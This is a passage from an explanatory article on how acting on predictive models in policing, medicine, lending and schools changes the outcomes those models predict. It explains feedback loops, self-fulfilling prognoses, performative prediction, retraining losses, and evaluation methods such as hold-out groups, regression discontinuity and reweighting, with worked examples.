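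Most small squares have no crime on most shifts, so a low match rate does not show that the software ranked places badly. In the Los Angeles test, the program's 4,680 squares contained 46 crimes, about one for every 100 squares, yet the program did nearly five times better than random choice. The Markup did not report how often random squares in Plainfield would have matched, but its figures show that an officer sent to a square the software chose there would almost always have found no crime to prevent.

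Plainfield's police said they never used the predictions to direct patrols, and records show officers at only 129 of the predicted locations. The predictions therefore had little chance to influence the crime records, which makes the test cleaner but means the Plainfield data cannot show whether a feedback loop would have formed. Only two of the 38 forces The Markup asked provided data on when officers had patrolled predicted areas, so few other forces can help answer that question.

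### Where the systems stand

The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in spring 2020, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*. Santa Cruz, California, became the first US city to ban predictive policing that June, and Oakland's council voted for a ban in January 2021. Wired reported in 2023 that Geolitica would close at the end of that year. Its customers were to move to a patrol platform run by SoundThinking, which had bought a rival forecasting product, HunchLab, in 2018. SoundThinking said it had not bought Geolitica's prediction code. Forecasting has become one feature of broader patrol software, so a police department's contract for such software does not show whether it uses predictions. The police in San Ramon, California, for example, subscribed to Geolitica's cheapest service, which did not include predictions.

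New projects are still starting. In February 2026 the University of South Florida and the police in Sarasota began a pilot that forecasts crime to help decide where to send patrols, according to *Камери, алгоритми й поліція* on the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал. Britain set up a national centre for police AI in June 2026 with £75 million over three years, though the early uses it cites are searching video and translating documents.

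Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban covers predictions about individuals, so it does not apply to a program that ranks streets by past burglaries.

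## Predictions that make themselves true or false

Doctors who act on a prediction often change the outcome. A prediction is self-fulfilling if acting on it helps bring about the predicted outcome, and self-defeating if acting on it prevents that outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hospital example of each. A model that predicts readmission can prompt staff to follow up with high-risk patients after discharge, which keeps some of them out of hospital. A model that predicts death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. If the hospital later compares the predictions with what happened, the readmission model will look wrong and the mortality model will look right, regardless of what would have happened without the predictions.

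### Two groups of patients

Even an accurate model can cause harm by making its own predictions come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It trains a model on past records to predict six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds it from the patients it helped and gives it to those it did not help.

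The case is hypothetical, but doctors do use some scores this way. For example, the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer helps them avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook, on the assumption that more treatment would be futile.

Suppose the centre has 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. While everyone receives radiotherapy, 30 patients in the slow-growing group and 60 in the fast-growing group die within six months. The model flags the fast-growing group, which gives it an AUROC of about 0.65.

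When a score has only two levels, its AUROC is the average of the model's sensitivity (the share of deaths it flagged, here 60 of 90) and its specificity (the share of survivors it did not flag, here 70 of 110), as the proofs in van Amsterdam and colleagues' 2023 preprint show.

When the centre stops treating the flagged patients, 75 of them die instead of 60. The 15 extra deaths make the model look better, raising its sensitivity to 75/105 and its specificity to 70/95, and therefore its AUROC to about 0.73.

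Suppose another hospital uses an equally accurate score as an alert that brings effective care to flagged patients. Bad outcomes among them fall from 60 to 30, the same number as among unflagged patients. The AUROC drops to 0.5, so the score looks no better than guessing even though its use spared 30 people a bad outcome. The table also shows what happens if the hospital changes the care of unflagged patients instead.

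| What the hospital does | Bad outcomes, 100 unflagged patients | Bad outcomes, 100 flagged patients | Total | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not use the score | 30 | 60 | 90 | 0.65 |
| Takes helpful treatment from flagged patients | 30 | 75 | 105 | 0.73 |
| Gives flagged patients effective extra care | 30 | 30 | 60 | 0.50 |
| Takes helpful treatment from unflagged patients | 45 | 60 | 105 | 0.58 |
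| Gives unflagged patients effective extra care | 15 | 60 | 75 | 0.74 |

The AUROC rises when the outcomes of the two groups become more different and falls when they become more similar. Neither change shows whether patients are better or worse off overall.

van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that a low AUROC after deployment, such as the one researchers found for Epic's first sepsis model in Michigan, may sometimes be a sign of success. This is possible in principle but unlikely to explain the Michigan result. A rough calculation from that study's counts suggests that the alert would have had to prevent about 1,400 cases of sepsis, more than half of those it would otherwise have flagged correctly, to pull the AUROC down from 0.76 to 0.63. Few hospital alerts have come close to such an effect.

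### Which models do harm and still look accurate

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove their results for a simple setting. A single yes-or-no fact, such as whether the tumour grows fast, divides patients into two groups. Before the model was introduced, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Afterwards they treat only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold, so exactly one group's care changes. The mix of patients stays the same.

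In this setting, using the model does harm exactly when it takes away a treatment that was helping a group or gives a group a treatment that hurts it. This condition does not depend on the model's accuracy on past records, so even excellent test results cannot guarantee that patients will benefit.

A model is self-fulfilling in their sense if its AUROC stays the same or rises after deployment. This always happens when the treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups and doctors give it to the patients with the higher predicted probability. If the outcome is survival and the treatment helps everyone, reserving it for patients with good prospects never lowers the AUROC. This policy is harmful if everyone was treated before and beneficial if no one was. If the model instead predicts a bad outcome, such as a heart attack, and doctors give the high-risk group a treatment that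 helps everyone, the AUROC falls.

An institution in this setting can therefore tell whether its model did harm from three facts: whether the predicted outcome is good or bad, whether everyone or no one received the treatment before the model was introduced, and whether the AUROC then rose or fell. In the radiotherapy case, the outcome is survival, everyone used to receive treatment, and the AUROC rose. Only the care of patients with poor prospects changed, so the gap between them and the other patients must have widened because they did worse.

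Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran numerical experiments in which they varied how much the treatment helped each group. Harmful policies raised the AUROC, in some cases by more than 0.1, even with treatment effects of ordinary size. This also happened when the treatment helped one group and hurt the other, a case the proof does not cover.

The assumption about past care is the hardest to satisfy. Hospitals were already sending asthmatics with pneumonia to intensive care before anyone built a model, and Spanish police were already protecting some women more closely than others. When past decisions varied from case to case, we can't use these three facts to interpret a change in the AUROC. The AUROC can also change because different patients arrive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend their method only for looking back at models that hospitals adopted without a proper test.

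### Calibration before and after

In the radiotherapy example, checking calibration would have shown a problem that the AUROC did not. A well-calibrated model gave the flagged group a 60% risk of death, but 75% of them died after the centre withdrew treatment.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove more generally that a model calibrated on past records stays calibrated after deployment only if, in each group, either the treatment did not change or the treatment does not affect the outcome. A calibrated score equals the group's rate of bad outcomes, under the old care before deployment and under the new care afterwards. The model gives the group the same score both times, so deployment cannot have changed the rate. The researchers conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions.

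This conclusion is too strong when a treatment has drawbacks that the predicted outcome does not capture. If the cancer centre had withdrawn radiotherapy from the slow-growing group, whom it did not help, survival would have stayed the same and the model would have remained calibrated. The patients would still have benefited by avoiding the side effects.

The result also requires that all patients with the same score be of the same kind. Suppose a 20% score covers two equally large groups of patients, and a new treatment cuts the risk to 10% in one group and raises it to 30% in the other. The score would still be perfectly calibrated on average, even though the treatment helped half the patients and harmed the rest.

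Calibration checks no longer reveal the problem once someone updates the model. If the cancer centre recalibrates its model on the new records, the model will predict a 75% risk of death for patients with fast-growing tumours, and this will be correct for as long as the centre withholds treatment.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example of a self-fulfilling prediction. ECMO is a scarce and risky treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital does not offer ECMO to anyone below 10%, so over the next five years such patients go without it and die. A retrained model then gives them a 0% chance. If ECMO had improved in the meantime, these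 records would not show it.

The threshold is based on the idea that the sickest patients gain least from treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that this may be true of someone with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a transplant, but that other patients with an equally high risk of death may still benefit. A model that predicts only the risk of death cannot distinguish between these patients.

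### Deaths that nobody can check

Doctors face the same problem when they make a prognosis without a model. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* describes Hans, a 62-year-old in a coma after a cardiac arrest. His doctors expect that he will never regain consciousness, or that his quality of life will be extremely poor if he does, and they agree with his family to withdraw life support. The decision may well be reasonable, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody can learn from the mistake, because Hans dies either way.

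Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, tried to estimate how often such a patient might have recovered. They studied 2,391 patients treated at one centre in Pittsburgh who were comatose after a cardiac arrest. Of these, 1,431 died with an uncertain outlook, most after doctors withdrew life support and the rest from organ failure or another arrest. Thirty-eight experts reviewed the cases in groups of three or four and estimated each patient's chance of waking and leaving hospital if treatment had continued. In 913 cases (64%), at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more.

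At least one expert put the chance at 10% or more in only 203 cases (14%), and all of a case's reviewers did so in 18. Most of these patients would probably have died anyway, but the experts knew that they had died, which may have lowered the estimates. Experts who worked at the treating hospital also gave lower estimates than those who worked elsewhere.

*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about. Even when patients would have died anyway, withdrawing their treatment affects what doctors can learn. If doctors withdraw life support from a patient who had no chance of survival and from one who had a 20% chance, the records show the same outcome for both.

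Many developers count all these deaths as failures to recover when they train a model. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* that a model trained this way largely learns when doctors stopped treatment in the past, rather than who could have recovered.

Ordinary tests don't show which way of counting patients whose care ended early is best. In *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025), Shen and colleagues compare ten models that count these patients differently. The models' AUROCs on patients with known outcomes did not differ significantly, but models with similar AUROCs could give quite different chances of recovery to patients whose outcomes nobody could observe. Those are the patients for whom a family or doctor would most want a prediction. Shen and colleagues used experts' estimates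 to compare the models on this group, but these estimates are opinions, and experts often disagree.

### When the data depend on the model

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a general theory of predictions that influence what they predict. Its example is a bank that charges higher interest to applicants it expects to default, which makes default more likely. Ordinary machine learning fits a model to data from a fixed source, but in this theory the source depends on which model the institution is using.

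Let θ stand for the model's adjustable numbers and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results when the institution acts on that model. If ℓ(Z; θ) is the model's error on a case Z, its performative risk is the average error on the cases it helps to produce:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

The usual response to changing data is to retrain the model on recent records. This chooses the next model to fit the cases that the current one produced:

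θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is stable if no other model would better fit the data that result from its use, so retraining on those data returns the same model. A model is optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's error on the data that result from its own use. Stable and optimal models can differ because retraining treats the latest data as fixed, whereas finding an optimal model requires accounting for how each candidate would change the data.

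Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and the same calculation works for loans. Suppose half of a bank's applicants have irregular incomes (X = 1) and half have steady ones (X = −1). The model predicts a default probability of ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the real difference in risk and ε is how strongly the bank's interest rates affect default. Let μ be 0.1 and ε be 0.25. The resulting default rates are unrealistically high but keep the numbers simple. The table shows the figures for applicants with irregular incomes. For those with steady incomes, each figure is 100% minus the one shown.

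| Model | Predicted default rate | Actual rate when the bank uses the model |
|---|---|---|
| Trained before the bank used any model | 60.0% | 62.5% |
| After one retraining | 62.5% | 63.1% |
| After two retrainings | 63.1% | 63.3% |
| Stable | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| Optimal | 70.0% | 65.0% |

The stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε), or 0.133, and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.2. The optimal model overestimates the risk by five points but has a slightly lower average squared error (0.2300 against 0.2322). Its error is lower because it drives the two groups' default rates further apart, which makes defaults easier to predict. It is optimal only in prediction error, and applicants with irregular incomes default most often under it. A bank that counted defaults in its measure of error would get a different optimal value.

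A stable model can still be bad for the people it scores. A model that gives transplant patients a 0% chance of survival because they never receive ECMO is stable. So is the forecast of 15.7 nursing days that an insurer could reach for patients who need 19 on average. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model can shape the data and still make predictions that match the outcomes, which raises the question of whether such predictions are worth having.

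### When retraining settles down

In the loan example, each retraining removes three-quarters of the remaining distance to the stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining always converges in this way, to a single stable model, if

ε < γ/β

In the general theorem, ε limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model. γ measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from the best fit, and β limits how quickly the slope of the error changes when the model or the data change. The condition εβ/γ < 1 means that people's outcomes must not react too strongly to small changes in the model. Each retraining then shrinks the distance to the stable model to at most εβ/γ times what it was. Under similar assumptions, any stable model is also close to an optimal one when ε is small.

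*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) notes that convergence slows as the ratio nears 1. Shrinking the distance to equilibrium a hundredfold takes four rounds of retraining if each round leaves 25% of it, and 90 if each leaves 95%.

If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose a hospital treats a certain kind of patient whenever the predicted risk is at least 50%, the treatment always works, and every untreated patient has the bad outcome. If the model predicts a 100% risk, doctors treat everyone and no bad outcomes occur. The retrained model then predicts 0%, so doctors stop treating and everyone has the bad outcome. The next model predicts 100%, and the cycle repeats forever. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical example with the same structure.

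Thresholds make such jumps more likely because a tiny change in a score can determine whether a person receives care. Across a whole hospital the effect is usually smoother, since patients' scores are spread out and only a few are close to the threshold. In the urn model of police patrols, if two districts have equal crime, the records reproduce any split of patrols between them, so there is no single stable model to converge to.

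According to *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), the standard convergence results still require the data to be only mildly sensitive to the model. An institution usually cannot check this condition, because it does not know how people's outcomes would respond to models it has not used. The theory also assumes that using the same model at two different times produces the same data, so it does not account for changes such as new treatments or a recession.

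Many institutions also face the selective labels problem from the bail studies. A bank, for example, learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on observed outcomes can move the model in the wrong direction and undermine the guarantee that it will converge.

### What retraining did in simulated hospitals

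*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022; final journal version 2023) simulates what happens when hospitals retrain their models on records that the models have influenced. The simulation uses the records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston.

In the first simulation, the researchers divided the Boston records into ten periods, trained a model on one period to predict death in intensive care, and simulated doctors using it in the next. For a chosen share of the patients the model had correctly predicted would die, they changed the recorded outcome to survival, as if its warning had saved them. For 1% of the patients it had correctly predicted would survive, they changed the outcome to death, as if staff had neglected them because of their low risk scores. They then retrained the model on the altered records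 and repeated the process.

After each retraining, the threshold was reset so that the model would catch 90% of deaths. When its warnings saved just 5% of the patients it correctly flagged, one retraining cut specificity from 0.44 to 0.27, which raised false alarms from 560 to 730 per 1,000 patients who would survive. The AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Performance fell mostly in the first two or three rounds, then levelled off.

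Specificity drops by 17 percentage points, or 39% of its original value. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* gives a range of 9% to 39% for the loss after one retraining. These figures are relative to the original specificity but are easy to mistake for percentage points.

The neglect assumption probably explains much of this fall. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die and the model flags 90 of them. If its warnings save 5% of those 90, only four or five deaths disappear from the records, which has little direct effect on specificity. The model also classifies about 400 survivors as safe, and if neglect kills 1% of them, it adds four deaths among patients who looked healthy. To catch 90% of all deaths, the hospital must lower its threshold until it flags about 94% of the other deaths. With an AUROC of 0.82, and scores that follow bell curves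 of equal width, this alone could lower specificity by up to ten points. Vaid and colleagues write that retraining impairs a model even with little or no neglect, but their headline figures include neglect.

The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk. This is potentially more dangerous than extra false alarms, because doctors may relax their care of patients who, like the asthmatics, look safe in the records only because of that care.

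A model can also spoil the data for a different model. In their second simulation, Vaid and colleagues simulated doctors using a model that predicts kidney injury, which can lead to death. They trained a new model to predict death from the resulting records. Of 1,074 deaths in those records, 404 had followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. When the kidney model's warnings prevented the injury in 5% of the patients it correctly flagged, 18 of these deaths became survivals, and the new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58. When the warnings prevented it in half of those patients, 185 deaths became survivals and specificity fell to 0.54. The reported losses are 8% to 15% of the original specificity. Unlike the retrained models, the new model tended to overestimate risk.

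In the third simulation, doctors used both models at once. If a doctor treats a patient because of the kidney score, the patient's condition may change and the death score calculated earlier may no longer apply. When doctors acted on 10% of the correct warnings, 259 of the models' predictions became outdated, and when they acted on 75%, 12,803 did. When every outdated prediction was counted as a failure, the kidney model's accuracy fell from 0.45 to 0.33 and the death model's from 0.49 to 0.35.

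These last figures overstate the damage to patients. An outdated prediction may still turn out to be right, and a hospital can run the model again after each change in treatment. Damage to training records is harder to undo. Vaid and colleagues tried leaving out patients whose care had changed because of a prediction and, separately, flagging them in the data, but neither method fully restored the model's performance. Hospitals can use either method only if they record when staff act on a prediction.

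The simulations assign successes and neglect by chance at fixed rates, but they don't occur that way in real hospitals. Nobody has shown losses this large in a working hospital. Epic's current sepsis model could have this problem, because hospitals can retrain it on records made while earlier alerts were in use. The four health systems that did so still got good results. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Girish Nadkarni, one of the study's senior authors, says the findings mean that predictive models need regular maintenance, not that they are unreliable. But the usual form of maintenance is retraining, which caused the losses in these simulations.

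## How to test a model whose predictions are acted upon

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department scored public school students in grades five to eight (roughly ages 10 to 14) on how likely they were to finish high school on time. Its Dropout Early Warning System used more than 40 facts about each student, including test scores, race, family income and the size of the school. Twice a year, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), schools received a list that marked each student green, yellow or red for low, moderate or high risk. The department recommended that schools attend first to the students marked red, about 11% of the total.

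A model's accuracy in use does not show whether using it helps, so the department needed to know both whether the scores were accurate and whether they led more students to graduate. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined both questions using the records of about 215,000 students.

The scores ranked students well, with an AUROC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of the students marked low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those at moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those at high risk. But the scores were poorly calibrated and consistently understated students' chances. That would not matter much for choosing whom to help first if the error were the same for everyone, but it was larger for White students. Among students with an actual graduation rate of 80%, White students had scores of around 35% and other students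 around 60%. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would therefore have reached White students before students of other races at equal risk.

### Comparing students on either side of a line

It is harder to establish whether the scores helped, because the department gave them to every district at once and left no comparison group. Perdomo and colleagues found one in the students near the threshold between two risk labels. Schools saw a high-risk label for students whose predicted chance of graduating was below about 75.5%, and a moderate-risk label in a different colour for those just above it. Yet a student at 75.4% has almost the same prospects as one at 75.6%.

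The method, which economists call regression discontinuity, has three steps:

1. Take only the students whose scores fall within a narrow band around the line, here one percentage point on each side.
2. Fit one trend to the graduation rates of the students below the line and another to those above it.
3. Measure the gap between the two trends where they meet the line. If the high-risk label brings effective help, graduation jumps for students just below the line.

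The jump was 4.8 percentage points, based on 1,888 students. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from a loss of 2.0 points to a gain of 11.6. Moving a student from low to moderate risk gave an estimated gain of 2.2 points, with a range from a loss of 2.7 to a gain of 7.1.

An effect of 4.8 points would be valuable, as it is about the difference in graduation rates between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th. If it applied to everyone marked high risk, about 340 more students in each year group of 65,000 would graduate on time. The same calculation at the ends of the range gives about 140 fewer graduates or 830 more, so the study cannot show whether the system worked. A study would need roughly four times as many students near the line to have a good chance of detecting an effect of this size.

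The comparison assumes that students' prospects change smoothly across the line, that nothing else switches at the same score and that nobody adjusts scores to move particular students across it. It also measures only the effect of the colour label on students near the line. A student with a 40% chance of graduating might gain far more or far less from help. If counsellors looked at the scores and ignored the colours, they would treat students at 75.4% and 75.6% alike, and the method would find no jump even if using the scores helped both.

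Perdomo and colleagues therefore ran another check, called predicting from predictions. They tested whether the score improved a forecast of graduation that already used all the facts behind the score. If it did, the score may have influenced students' outcomes. The check can work because the state trained new models every year, so students with the same facts could receive different scores in different years. This check also could not rule out that the system had no effect.

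Spain's interior ministry could probably compare women just above and just below a VioGén cut-off using records it already holds, without denying anyone protection. It would have to group women by the level the program first assigned, because officers can raise levels. It would also have to allow for the extra attacks that come to light through closer police contact, because these could make better protection look worse.

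### Why an accurate score may not have helped

A school can know which students are in danger and still have no effective way to help them. Perdomo and colleagues suspect that schools lacked the guidance and resources to turn a warning into help. The main analysis covered only the districts that logged on to see the scores at least once a year, about two-thirds of the total, so the result can't be explained by districts never looking at the scores. But a login does not show that anyone then tutored or counselled a student.

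Schools may also have learned little new from the scores. Wisconsin's districts are heavily segregated by income, and five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. Perdomo and colleagues trained a model that used only facts about schools and districts, such as size and spending per student, and compared it with one that also used facts about individuals. Among the 11% of students each model rated most at risk, 68% graduated for the first model and 61% for the second. They argue that help that raised graduation rates by five points would do as much good for either group, since both have plenty of room to improve.

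That argument depends on the same help working equally well for both groups, which the study did not test. A school-level model also gives every student in a district the same score, so it overlooks those who struggle in good schools. Still, it helps direct money towards smaller classes and better buildings, which no individual score can do. Perdomo told The Markup that this approach was "much more actionable".

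### Running the model silently

An institution can partly test a model before anyone acts on its scores by doing a silent run. It connects the model to its live records, stores each score where staff cannot see it, and later compares the scores with the outcomes. Three Boston-area hospitals did this with Epic's revised sepsis model.

A silent run shows how well the model predicts for these patients, on this institution's data, under their current care. This assumes that staff don't see the scores and that no other model is already influencing care. If an older alert keeps running during the test, the outcomes reflect its effects.

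A silent run, in which the model scores patients but staff don't see the scores, can't show whether staff would use them well or what would happen if care changed. In the pneumonia project, it would have confirmed the model's rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die, because those patients would still have received the intensive care that lowered their risk.

The main drawback of a silent run is delay. Sepsis develops within hours or days, so a large hospital can gather enough cases in a few months. Wisconsin scored eighth-grade students at the start of the school year, so a silent run there would have taken nearly five years to show who graduated. If the model is useful, no one benefits from it during that time.

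### Keeping some people out

Once a silent run ends and the institution begins to use the model, new records reflect the model's influence, and retraining on them can make the model worse. A hold-out group still provides records without that influence.

*Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes SPARRA, a score that estimates a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next 12 months. Scotland's public health agency calculates it every month for almost the whole population, and family doctors can look up their patients' scores. When doctors act on the scores, they change the records from which the next version would learn.

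The agency used the third version of SPARRA from 2013 to 2023 without updating it. Liley and colleagues built the fourth from records made between 2013 and 2018, while doctors could see the third version's scores. The new version ranks patients better, with an AUROC of 0.80 against 0.78. The 50,000 people it rated most at risk included about 4,000 more who were later admitted than the old version's top 50,000. But some of the patterns it learned may reflect how doctors responded to the old scores.

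To use a hold-out group, the agency would proceed as follows:

1. Choose some people at random and give their doctors no score for them. They keep access to every treatment.
2. Give doctors the scores of everyone else.
3. Train the next model only on the outcomes of the people held out.
4. Draw a new group before the next update, so that the same people do not go without a score each time.

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, work out how large the group should be. Let N be the number of people, n the number held out, k₁ the average harm to a person without a score, and k₂(n) the average harm to a person whose score comes from a model trained on n people. The total harm is

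ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n)

Withholding the model's score from more people exposes more of them to the harm of going without it. It also gives the next model more data, which lowers the harm to everyone else, but each extra person improves the model less than the one before.

Suppose a health service covers 400,000 people. Without a score, 25 of every 1,000 have the bad outcome, and with a perfectly trained score 20 of every 1,000 do. A score trained on n people leads to 1,250/n more cases per 1,000 than the perfectly trained score. The table shows the extra cases compared with using the perfectly trained score for everyone.

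| People held out | Extra cases among them | Extra cases among everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 499 | 504 |
| 2,500 | 13 | 199 | 211 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 49 | 99 |
| 40,000 | 200 | 11 | 211 |
| 100,000 | 500 | 4 | 504 |

The best holdout size here is 10,000 people, or 2.5% of the population. Holding out 2,500 is as bad as holding out 40,000, so it is safer to err on the large side. In this example the best size grows with the square root of the population, so a service with four times as many people would hold out 20,000, or 1.25%.

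Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied their method to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, their two algorithms gave hold-out sets of about 10,300 and 13,300 women. These are calculations for a realistic case, using rates from published studies and models trained on synthetic data. No clinic has tried the method.

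They also prove that, under their assumptions, total harm can grow much more slowly than the population if the service uses a hold-out group, but grows in proportion to the population if the service either never updates the model or retrains it on everyone. One assumption is that the true risks drift enough to make updating necessary, which may not hold in Scotland over short periods. Liley and colleagues found that a model trained on data up to 2014 predicted admissions just as well through 2017, but that is only three years, and the agency used version three for ten.

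A hold-out group also works only if doctors do not apply what they have learned from scores to patients who have none. The judge in the Dane County bail experiment may have done this with defendants. One remedy is to hold out whole clinics, so that each doctor works either with scores or without them.

What the group reveals is the risk under ordinary care without the model, so it would not have corrected the asthma rule either.

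### Randomizing who sees the score

Researchers can use the same random draw to measure whether a model helps by comparing outcomes with and without the score, as they did in the bail experiment. They must compare everyone assigned to each group, including cases where the decision-maker ignored the score, because the effect of adopting a model depends partly on how often decision-makers ignore it.

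For this purpose, *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) treats a hold-out group much like the control group of a trial. Equal groups usually measure an effect most precisely, whereas updating a model needs only a small hold-out group. In the example above, comparing the 10,000 people held out with everyone else would give a margin of error of about 3 cases per 1,000, which is small enough to detect a score that prevents 5 cases per 1,000 but not one that prevents 2.

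*Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* reports a trial in Wales of software similar to Scotland's, which estimated patients' risk of emergency admission. The 32 general practices in the trial, covering 230,099 people, started using the software in random order, so those still waiting served as the comparison for those that had begun. This design is called a stepped wedge trial.

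The score was meant to help doctors keep people out of hospital, but emergency admissions rose by 1%, time in hospital by 3%, outpatient visits by 5%, and health service costs by £76 per person. Doctors who examine high-risk patients more closely may find more that needs treatment, and some of that treatment may help the patients. The Welsh health service introduced payments for focusing on high-risk patients at around the same time, so the score may not have been the only cause.

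Trials in other fields show why an institution should test the whole process from score to outcome. Liu and colleagues describe a pilot in which researchers randomized whether job-centre caseworkers could see which training programme a model recommended for each client. The caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations. At Georgia State University, a six-year randomized trial of advising guided by student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points, but most of that gain may have come from the advising itself rather than the scores.

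Schools have also run such trials of early warning systems. Perdomo and colleagues describe one that randomly assigned about half of 73 schools, with 38,000 students in all, to adopt a system. After a year, chronic absence was slightly lower in those schools, but the system had no effect on suspensions or low grades. The trial was too short to measure graduation, the outcome these systems predict.

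### Reweighting the untreated

Institutions often cannot randomize treatment, or have not done so, and must rely on records in which staff chose whom to treat. Reweighting uses these records to estimate what would have happened if nobody had been treated.

Suppose a hospital model flags 200 patients as likely to return within 30 days and predicts that 45% of them will if no one arranges a follow-up appointment. Half live alone, and 60% of those would return without follow-up. The other half live with family, and 30% of those would, so the prediction is exactly right. Staff arrange follow-up for 80 of the patients living alone and 20 of the others, which halves their risk.

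| | Living alone | Living with family | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Left without follow-up | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Of these, returned | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| Chance of going without follow-up | 20% | 80% | |
| Weight of each such patient | 5 | 1.25 | |
| Weighted number of patients | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Weighted number who returned | 60 | 30 | 90 |

If the hospital counts all 200 patients, including those who got follow-up, 63 returned (32%), and the model seems to exaggerate the risk. If it counts only the 100 without follow-up, 36% returned, which is too low because staff left mostly the safer patients without it. Reweighting corrects for this by counting each patient without follow-up as 1 divided by the chance that a similar patient went without it, so each of the 20 who live alone counts as five people. The result is 90 of 200, or 45%, which is the correct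 return rate without follow-up.

If staff trust the model and follow up every patient who lives alone, the chance of going untreated is zero for that group, and the weight, 1 divided by zero, is undefined. The records contain no patient living alone who went without help, so that group's risk without help could be anything from 0% to 100%. For all 200 flagged patients, it could be anywhere from 15% to 65%. If staff follow up everyone the model flags, the records give no evidence of whether the flags were right.

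The method gradually becomes less reliable as this point approaches. If only one patient living alone goes untreated, that patient represents 100, and the estimate is 65% if the patient returns and 15% if not. Because staff are more likely to act on a model they trust, the method tends to fail for the models that hospitals rely on most.

Reweighting also assumes that the records contain everything that influenced both the decision to treat and the outcome. If a nurse arranges follow-up because a patient seems confused, and nobody records the confusion, the untreated patients are healthier than their records suggest. The hospital cannot detect this from the records. Randomizing the treatment removes the problem, because the hospital then sets each patient's chance of treatment, but some patients must go without help that staff would have given them.

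### Watching a model in use

A single test is weak evidence of how a model will perform next year, when patients, treatments or staff habits may have changed. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024) adapts the control charts that factories use to detect faulty production. Its example is also a model of hospital readmission, where staff choose between a follow-up appointment within five days and none.

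A control chart keeps a running total. Suppose the hospital wants at least 30% of flagged patients to be ones who would return without follow-up. The chart adds 0.3 for each flagged patient who does not return and subtracts 0.7 for each who does. If 30% return, the total stays level on average. If the share falls to 20%, the total grows by an average of 0.1 per patient, or 10 after 100 patients. The chart sounds an alarm when the total passes a set limit. But successful follow-up also reduces returns, so a simple chart can sound an alarm because the follow-up is working.

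Feng and colleagues compared six charts that correct for this. They combined two sources of data, ordinary records and randomized follow-up, with three standards for the model:

- Its predictions must be right often enough on average.
- They must be right often enough within each of several chosen groups of patients.
- Its estimated risks must not be more extreme than the true ones in any group.

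The charts were tested only on simulated patients. The risk rose suddenly after the 500th patient, either in all patients or only in some, and each chart's limit was set to give a 10% probability of a false alarm over 4,000 patients. A naive chart, which ignored how staff chose whom to follow up, was inconsistent in how quickly it detected the change. It was the fastest when the risk changed for everyone, partly because the share of correct flags it recorded had already dropped when staff began using the model. In other cases it was among the slowest.

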